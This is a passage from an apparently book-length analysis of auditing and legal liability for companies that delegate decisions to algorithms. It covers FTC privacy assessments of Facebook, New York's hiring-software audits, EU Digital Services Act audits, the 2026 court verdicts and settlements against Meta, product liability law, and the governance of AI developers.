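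The FTC could have asked for more. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this work "on the cheap". Delegation to software explains little of the failure, since an accountant who let a shop write its own definition of profit would also overlook losses.

### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which took effect in 2020 and lasts 20 years, changed the assessor's job by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and not to rely mainly on what management asserts. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Every quarter, the assessor reports to a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must also each certify compliance every quarter, and they personally face civil and criminal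 penalties for false certification.

These terms address two of the conditions for control by informing the board and giving named executives a reason to act on the information. They also take some privacy decisions out of Zuckerberg's sole control. He and other employees cannot dismiss the compliance officers; only the privacy committee can.

The first assessment under the new order was much more critical. The consulting firm Protiviti examined the six months to April 2021 in a 230-page report. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reports that Protiviti found the foundations of an effective programme in place but said "substantial additional work" was required. Protiviti measured the programme against principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, and said it had not relied on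 management's assertions.

The contrast with PwC's opinion suggests, but does not prove, that an assessor's instructions affect its findings. Protiviti was a different firm assessing a programme that Facebook had just completely rebuilt, and a consultant who praised Facebook's privacy without reservation in 2021 would have looked foolish.

Outsiders could read little of the report. The FTC and Facebook blacked out the specific weaknesses and the number of privacy staff. In one paragraph quoted in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the assessor evaluates the "coverage, consistency and efficacy" of a process whose name is missing. Swift traces the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, under which the FTC must accept a company's view of what is confidential unless it can show that the company does not treat the information as confidential.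 A company has good reasons to hide a security weakness from hackers, but the redactions also prevent researchers and customers from judging whether the assessor was thorough.

In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's findings to argue for a stricter order. It proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps. The assessor could then have delayed a product as well as criticised it. Meta called the move a "political stunt" and objected in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year order, and that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report again.

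Meta had a point about the six months, since few new programmes have no gaps. A rule that blocks every launch over any material gap would also put assessors under great pressure to call gaps immaterial. But the FTC's case also concerned Zuckerberg's promise in March 2018 that Facebook would cut off an app's access to a person's data if the person had not used the app for three months.

According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, the software that enforced this promise blocked an app's direct requests for an inactive user's data but could miss requests made through a friend who still used the app. A Facebook engineer noticed the flaw while looking at the code in June 2020, more than two years after the promise. A review of policies would not have found it, because the policy was correct. An auditor would have had to set up two test accounts,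 leave one idle for three months and request that account's data through the other.

The flaw illustrates a problem specific to software better than Cambridge Analytica does. If a clerk told to stop sending out files sent some by mistake, a colleague could see which ones had gone. A witness whose testimony the FTC cited said that confirming a piece of data had never been used in a feature meant checking a "long tail" of rarely used systems.

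### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on public disclosure rather than private reports to a regulator. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates have needed an independent audit of it for bias, done within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a program recommends 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 42 / 50 = 0.84. The law requires these figures by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum. An employer who published a ratio of 0.5 would still meet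 the audit requirement, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a program only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the program's output must be, roughly, the only factor, outweigh every other factor or override a person's conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters still make the real choice can conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to publish that conclusion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer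 that breaks the law from one outside its scope. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse figures may have decided that the law did not apply to them, though good software would produce the same pattern.

The exemption depends on the same distinction that caused trouble with rents. A recruiter who reads only the program's top twenty applications has delegated the rejection of everyone else, even if she chooses freely among the twenty. An investigator would need to see how often applicants outside the top twenty got interviews to tell whether she had delegated those rejections.

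Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible cases. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected most of the calls.

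A system that acts only on complaints is poorly suited to this kind of harm, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved and cannot see how it treated anyone else.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves no doubt about which companies need an audit, because the European Commission designates them. They are the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

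The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion about any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a platform performs across all its duties. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its reply, except for confidential parts. The company can therefore lawfully reject the auditor's advice, but the Commission can read its reasons and investigate.

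Article 41 requires each large platform to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. Their head reports directly to the management body, which at most companies is the board, and nobody can remove the head without that body's approval.

Some duties concerning ranking are easy to audit. A platform must offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can open the app and check that the option exists and works. Others are much harder. The platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its design, including risks to public debate and to minors, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Two competent auditors could examine the same feed and disagree about whether the platform had done enough.

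The Commission's own findings show how much depends on this kind of judgment. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission issued a preliminary finding in April 2026 that Meta's Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep children under 13 off their services, and another in July that their design was addictive. The July findings named infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, all of which any auditor could have seen by using the apps. Meta can still contest the findings, and a breach could cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

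By then the yearly audit requirement had applied to both services for well over two years. The audits may have helped the Commission decide where to look, but they did not settle whether the design was acceptable, so the Commission had to investigate using its own powers. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading paid check marks, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. These involved narrower duties, and the Commission could compare each with a fairly specific rule, but it has no such rule for a feed that may keep teenagers awake.

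### The auditor that Meta must accept

The August 2026 consent judgment that settled the states' case over teenagers gives an auditor more detailed powers than either FTC order. A committee of six attorneys general, from both parties, chooses the auditor jointly with Meta. The two sides had until late October to agree, and a dispute procedure applies if they cannot. Within 90 days of the appointment, the committee, Meta and the auditor must agree on a work plan with methods and measures. If they fail, the auditor sets a reasonable one.

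The auditor may see any relevant information that is not legally privileged, including raw data and internal messages, and may question staff. If Meta withholds a privileged document, it must describe the document. The auditor also has the right to raise concerns with the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General.

Each report covers four quarters. Meta gets a draft and 30 days to comment, and the auditor issues the final version 30 days later. In it, the auditor must state whether there were material gaps, on what evidence, and whether Meta has closed them. Meta then has to prepare a plan to correct any gaps, get the auditor's approval and start work within 90 days. The public will see only a summary, but it must include what the auditor recommended and whether Meta did it.

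Several of the criteria are numerical limits. Within a year, any age-checking method that Meta buys from another company must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. An accredited laboratory has to test the method every year. The limits for Meta's own methods are looser at first.

Meta still sets one of the standards itself, a target for how many accounts of children under 13 it will find and remove in the second year. The auditor then reports to the states on whether the target is reasonable, a check that PwC's assessments of Facebook apparently lacked.

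JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* says most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but PPC Land reports that the auditor's term ends 120 days after the fifth final report. If the reports are yearly, the term would end in about 2032, about four years before those obligations do. The auditor is also not allowed to examine whether Meta tells the truth about its safety features. The judgment forbids misleading statements about them but leaves enforcement to the states.

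Meta pays the auditor's reasonable costs and can challenge them as excessive, but the auditor does not depend on Meta's goodwill to get or keep the job, because the states share the choice of auditor. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others consider the auditor key to the settlement, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which took its own case against Meta to judgment, did not get comparable terms.

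Illinois will extend yearly audits to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend heavily on their criteria. If auditors check only whether a developer follows the safety policy it wrote for itself, the audits will be circular in the same way as those Gray found at Facebook and Google. Auditors will learn more if they also test the models or ask whether the policy leaves out a serious danger, but they will then have to defend judgments on which experts disagree.

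### Who pays the auditor

An algorithm auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Financial audits have the same weakness, despite much firmer standards. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years. In 2020, €1.9 billion of the company's reported cash turned out not to exist.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent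 technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone, but it does show that better terms can make the same profession far more honest. Of the schemes for auditing algorithms, the Meta judgment comes closest to these terms because the company no longer chooses the auditor alone, although nobody repeats the auditor's measurements. Under Local Law 144 and the DSA, the company still picks and pays the auditor.

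Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure than a social media feed's effect on public debate. When the standard is vague, even an honest auditor can do little more than give an opinion, and the company can always find another expert who disagrees. Paying auditors from a central fund would not solve this problem.

### Systems that change after the audit

A company can change its software the day after an audit ends. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a hiring program has an impact ratio of 0.84 for women, and in March the supplier updates the model, which lowers the ratio to 0.70. The employer can keep displaying the January audit until the following winter. Facebook changed the weights in its ranking formula several times between 2018 and 2020, so an audit of the formula in any one month would soon have been out of date.

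A software update can introduce a new bias into every hiring decision overnight, whereas a firm rarely replaces all its recruiters at once with people who share a new prejudice. But the firm can also run the same test applications through the program after every update and compare the results within minutes, which it cannot do with a human recruiter without the recruiter noticing. The FTC's 2019 order took a step towards such testing when it required Facebook to review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before launch.

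If an auditor uses a fixed set of tests and the developer knows them, the developer can improve the program on those cases and nowhere else. The auditor therefore needs to keep some tests secret and replace them from time to time.

### Published audits that changed products

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through the software. They needed no permission, because anyone could submit photographs. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. They published these figures and named the companies.

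*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within about seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for that of Kairos, a smaller company.

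The comparison suggests that being named in public made a difference, since all five companies could have read the first study. But two unnamed companies are a small control group, and the named ones may already have been planning improvements. The new versions might also have improved more on photographs like those in the test than on others.

This audit had no legal force, and the companies did not pay for it. It used one clear criterion that anyone could check, and it named the products that did badly. The companies also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers who buy recognition software want it to be accurate. Facebook would have been harder to embarrass into changing its ranking formula, since the posts that made people angry also kept them commenting. When a defect earns a company money, publishing the findings probably won't be enough unless a regulator can also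 order a change.

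## Liability for harm done by algorithms

Courts can order a company to change a product and can also make it pay for the harm the product has done. If a defect is profitable, a large enough payment cancels the profit. If managers expect the company to pay, liability can give them the reason to act that Facebook's managers lacked.

### Grounds for making a company pay

A company is liable for *negligence* if it fails to take reasonable care and thereby harms someone to whom it owed that care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand treated reasonable care as taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a $2,000 guard on the hardware chain's key-cutting machine would remove a 1% risk of a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $5,000, so the chain is negligent if it leaves the guard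 off.

*Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts have traditionally applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. *Product liability* covers injuries from defective products. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing flaw, such as a cracked casing on a drill. If the fault lies in the design or the warnings, American courts usually ask whether the maker had a reasonable alternative, which is close to a negligence test.

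A *statutory penalty* is a sum that a legislature sets for each breach of a law. The state collects it without having to prove how much harm the breach did. How the court counts breaches can greatly affect the total, because one program or public statement can reach millions of people.

Delegating a decision to an algorithm makes negligence harder to prove, because courts only consider whether people were careful. The plaintiff has to find a careless human choice, such as releasing the program without testing it. In a product liability case, the plaintiff can instead start from the product and what it did.

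### When liability deters

A company that cares only about money will avoid doing harm if the harm costs the company at least as much as it costs the victims. In the economic theory that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), liability deters fully when:

probability of paying × amount ÷ (1 + r)^t ≥ harm

Here t is the number of years until payment and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company can earn on the money while it waits.

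Suppose a company's software will do $100 million of harm and a fix would cost $40 million. The table uses a discount rate of 8%.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company always pays in full, at once | 1 × $100m | $100m |
| Victims can prove their case only half the time | 0.5 × $100m | $50m |
| They also wait eight years for the money | 0.5 × $100m ÷ 1.08^8 | $27m |
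| An insurer also pays three-quarters | 0.5 × $25m ÷ 1.08^8 | $6.8m |
| The company has no insurance and only $30m in assets | 0.5 × $30m ÷ 1.08^8 | $8.1m |

The company does better to buy the fix if it is certain to pay damages, or even if it has a 50% chance of having to pay promptly. If it has a 50% chance of paying and can also expect an eight-year wait, it saves money by leaving the software alone. To make up for the doubtful proof and the delay, a court would have to award $370 million, 3.7 times the harm. American juries can do something like this with *punitive damages*, which they add to compensation as punishment.

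The effect of insurance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer inspects the software and charges $30 million more for the unfixed version, the company still has a strong reason to fix the software. An insurer that charges every customer the same premium removes most of that reason.

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care, because any loss beyond its assets falls on somebody else. A small supplier whose program screens job applicants for hundreds of large employers could easily be judgment-proof.

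The formula leaves out reputation and conscience, so a company may behave well even when the condition is not met. Some firms do not need liability to deter them. Knight Capital, for example, lost far more from its own error than it paid in penalties. Penalties far above the harm can also drive useful products off the market.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Cases against Meta in 2026 tested several of these grounds. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting the risks its platforms posed to teenagers. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

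The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The state asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users, the Kiowa County Press reported. The jury accepted 37,500 users, with two violations each. It evidently did not believe that better information would have changed every teenager's behavior.

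A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. She won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, was $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

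The companies relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers avoided it by attacking design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that the trial judge rejected the Section 230 argument in June and refused a new trial. Meta appealed in July, arguing that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Carter (2026) doubted from the start that either March verdict would survive an appeal, in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*.

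A $4.2 million payment is negligible for Meta, but individuals and families have brought more than 3,000 similar claims against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, and school districts have brought about 1,300 more. If Meta had to pay $4.2 million on each of 3,000 claims, it would owe $12.6 billion. This figure only indicates scale, because the first case to reach a jury is a poor guide to the average claim. Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

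### New Mexico's nuisance order

New Mexico also argued that Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, a serious interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or public health. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this claim without a jury. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and, on 6 August, ordered it to pay $567 million over five years, including $420 million to fund treatment for young people.

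A nuisance claim makes attribution easier because the state does not have to prove which feature harmed which child. Biedscheid acknowledged that genes, family, neighbourhood and much else affect mental health, but he found that problematic social media use was one cause of the state's crisis, citing federal health advisories and Meta's own documents. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app.

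The evidence on Instagram's recommendations is the most directly relevant to delegation. In June 2019 an internal review found that 26% of the people the software recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. No employee would have made those recommendations by hand, certainly not in such numbers, so the harm depended on the algorithm. But after the review, people at the company knew about the problem and were responsible for fixing it.

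Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps, including a monthly limit of 90 hours for users under 18, but he would not order Meta to verify ages when its competitors did not have to. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, compare the combined $942 million from the jury and the judge with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns that much in less than six days. Its shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling, which Meta promised to appeal.

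### The settlement with nearly all states

The states' case against Meta over teenagers opened in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August. Twenty-nine states accused the company of collecting data from children under 13, and four of them also accused it of encouraging compulsive use and misleading families. Meta had calculated that it could face up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. It settled in the second week without admitting liability, and the judge entered the consent judgment on 26 August.

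News reports put the settlement at anything from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land took these amounts from the agreement's own schedules:

| Part of the settlement | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to 51 states and territories | $11,657m | $5,024m |
| Privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica | $459m | none |
| States' legal costs | $75m | none |
| Total | $12,191m | $5,024m |

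The two totals add up to about $17.2 billion. New Jersey's attorney general announced $17.1 billion, which matches the sum without the legal costs. Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion, and the difference is almost certainly a payment to Texas, which is not among the 51. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta agreed separately to pay Texas up to $1 billion.

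Meta owes the states an extra $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable rules for teenagers, including a limit of one hour a day per app, a block from 10pm to 7am and age checks. The most profitable of the three must also owe the states a comparable sum. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though their agreement could help trigger the extra payment. It may think the payment worthwhile, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can currently move to TikTok. The conditions also give the states a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

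The judgment orders these changes for users under 18:

- By default, they lose access after two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can relax these limits.
- Meta must mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, and interrupt long sessions with prompts.
- It must hide the number of likes by default and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
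- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and personalised ranking.

The two-hour daily limit and the night-time block last five years, or ten if the rivals join. Messages and videos of 22 minutes or more do not count towards the limit, so Meta has a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos. Meta can still largely choose the ranking objective for those who keep the personalised feed, but it must interrupt repeated exposure to sensitive subjects such as weight loss. An outside auditor will check compliance with most of these terms.

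The guaranteed instalments come to $1.17 billion a year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so each instalment equals about two days' revenue, or three days' if the rivals join and the conditional part falls due. Profit is a fairer comparison, and each guaranteed instalment is about 2% of a year's profit. Paying over time reduces the burden further, since the ten guaranteed instalments, discounted at 8%, were worth about $8.8 billion when Meta signed.

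Meta's accounts show the cost more clearly because the company had to record most of it at once. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter. Without that charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11%. The claim in Patton's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (2026) is defensible, since Meta's capital spending in that quarter alone was nearly three times what it had guaranteed the states over a decade.

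Meta's shares were up about 2.2% on the morning of the settlement, but that does not prove the payment was too small to matter. Share prices respond to how events differ from what investors expected, and some investors may have feared a far larger penalty. The product changes might also cost Meta more than the instalments if teenagers spend much less time on its apps, but nobody outside the company can measure that yet.

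### The $25 billion privacy judgment

New Mexico had stayed out of the settlement and took its own case to trial. The case concerned Facebook's public statements, mainly about privacy and who could get users' data, and not how the company ranked posts. On 25 September a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. The jury multiplied the 26 statements by their potential audience in the state to reach about 43.9 million violations, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.

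At $5,000 per violation, the maximum came to $219.5 billion. In October the judge, Francis Mathew, reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, he found that Facebook had continued to make privacy promises after its own employees warned it could not keep them. Facebook had also promised to tell users when an app misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands.

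Lawyers who expect a reduction on appeal focus on how violations were counted. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, and the jury did not find that any particular person had read or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked how many times one company can deceive the same person. Another professor, Daryl Lim, replied that size alone does not make the penalty invalid, because the state's law allows a penalty for each wilful violation. Both have a point, but under the same law jurors found 75,000 violations when they counted teenagers whose behaviour would have changed, and 43.9 million when they counted everyone who might have seen a statement. A company can hardly assess a risk in advance when the method of counting changes it so much.

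Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought the appeal could take three or four years, during which interest runs at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. If Meta lost after four years, it would owe about $40 billion, worth $29 billion now at a discount rate of 8%, so the delay would make the penalty heavier. But the interest doesn't cover the years before the judgment, and the evidence included a newspaper article that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2010.

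New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares traded 2% higher after the announcement (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*) and rose by as much as 7% after Meta published its results later that day (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*). Investors may have expected a successful appeal or cared more about the results.

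If the judgment stands, companies will have a good reason to check that their software does what their executives promise. They could also protect themselves by promising less and leaving the software unchanged.

### Who answers for a program's decision

Attribution means showing that a particular defendant is legally responsible for a particular harm. Three cases against other companies show how hard this is when a customer, supplier or driver is also involved.

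In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

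The airline said it would comply, which ended the dispute. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Attribution was easy because one company ran the chatbot, sold the ticket and kept the money. Deterrence is harder because the passenger won only about C$812, including interest and fees, and few people would go to a tribunal for so little. If one in a hundred misled passengers sued and won, the airline would pay about 1% of the harm.

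In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company that sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and said it had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants.

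In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Workday denies that the software discriminated, and Lin's preliminary ruling did not decide the question. If the agency theory holds, delegation will make more companies potentially liable, and a supplier that can correct the program for every customer at once will have a reason to do so.

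In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he was not watching the road. In August 2025 a jury found Autopilot defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla one-third responsible, making its share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

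The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had already said it would appeal. Including punitive damages, the award is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, compared with 3.7 times in the worked example. Dividing responsibility by percentage also suits delegated decisions better than blaming one party. The driver was careless, but a system that steers for long stretches makes that kind of carelessness more likely. The plaintiffs obtained important crash data only after their expert recovered it from the car's computer.

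### European liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

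Liability under the directive is strict. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the company still controls the product, for example through updates. This rule matters for programs that change or keep learning.

Several provisions make attribution easier. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or another business in the supply chain, which reduces the risk that the victim cannot reach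 a defendant.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would probably cover the Tesla crash. A teenager with diagnosed depression might try to sue a social network under it, though proving that the feed was defective would be hard. Tenants who overpaid and applicants whom a program wrongly rejected could not sue under it, because it excludes purely financial loss and discrimination.

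The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did, which could have helped a rejected applicant. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Such victims now depend on national law and on the EU's rules against discrimination.

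### Insurers exclude AI

Insurers paid the $190 million settlement for Meta's directors, but some now want to avoid paying for harm done by AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American market, has offered insurers clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause for directors' and professional liability policies, which would exclude almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions.

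For the company in the worked example, losing its insurance would raise the expected cost of the harm from $6.8 million to $27 million, if it could afford to pay. The higher figure would be a stronger deterrent, but it is still less than the cost of the fix. If the company had only $30 million, its victims could recover no more than that. Insurance exclusions therefore deter rich companies most, and the customers of small companies may end up with nothing.

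Insurance exclusions for AI also create a new dispute over what caused a claim. If a delivery van with AI-planned routes hits a cyclist and the policy has a broad exclusion, the insurer can say that the claim arose from AI, and the company will say that it arose from the driver. Insurers that test a program and price the risk would probably do more for safety than insurers that refuse to cover it. A few specialist firms sell such cover, but the records of past losses they need to set premiums are still scarce.

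### Whether large awards change conduct

The events of 2026 are good evidence that liability can force a company to make changes it had resisted. Within six months, courts imposed limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram that Facebook's researchers, board and auditors had not achieved. The states could bring cases that no single family could afford, and the threat of a $1.4 trillion penalty gave Meta a reason to settle on terms that affect its product.

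The payments came late, and Meta could afford them. Discounted at 8% to 2018, the guaranteed instalments were worth about $4.8 billion. A Facebook manager who had foreseen their size and timing that year, but saw only a one-in-four chance of ever paying, would have put the expected cost at $1.2 billion, or about 2% of the year's revenue. Whether this falls short of the deterrence condition depends on the size of the harm, and no court has put a total figure on it. Still, it is hard to believe that a risk of that size would have outweighed the gains from years of higher engagement.

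Liability has long been slow to make firms pay for harm, even when no algorithm was involved. American states reached their major settlement with the tobacco industry in 1998, decades after scientists had linked smoking to cancer. Software makes some harms harder to trace, because each person sees a different feed and nobody chose it by hand. But it also produces evidence, such as Meta's internal test of which users Instagram recommended to dangerous adults.

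The important change for the next company is that it is more likely to have to pay. Before March 2026, its lawyers could reasonably have advised that Section 230 would probably defeat a claim about the design of a feed. They can no longer be so confident, so the same $100 million of possible harm deserves more attention than it did a year ago. If the appeal courts overturn the verdicts, the probability of paying will fall again, though Meta will still owe the states the instalments it has guaranteed.

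## Boards and trusts at AI companies

Meta changed its apps for teenagers only after the states threatened it with penalties, but liability works less well against the worst dangers that AI developers describe. If an AI model helped someone kill a million people, even a very rich developer would be judgment-proof, meaning that it could pay for only a fraction of the harm. To try to deal with this problem, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each gave a body other than its ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors. The aim was to let people with a reason to put safety before profit overrule people without such a reason.

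### What a public benefit corporation changes

Both companies are now *public benefit corporations*, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

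Suppose that delaying a new model by six months would cost a developer $1 billion in profit. Directors of an ordinary company can usually approve the delay if they believe a disaster would cost shareholders more. Their legal position is weaker if they accept that shareholders will lose overall and delay the model anyway to protect strangers. Directors of a public benefit corporation may do this openly. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, this protects them from investor lawsuits over safety decisions.

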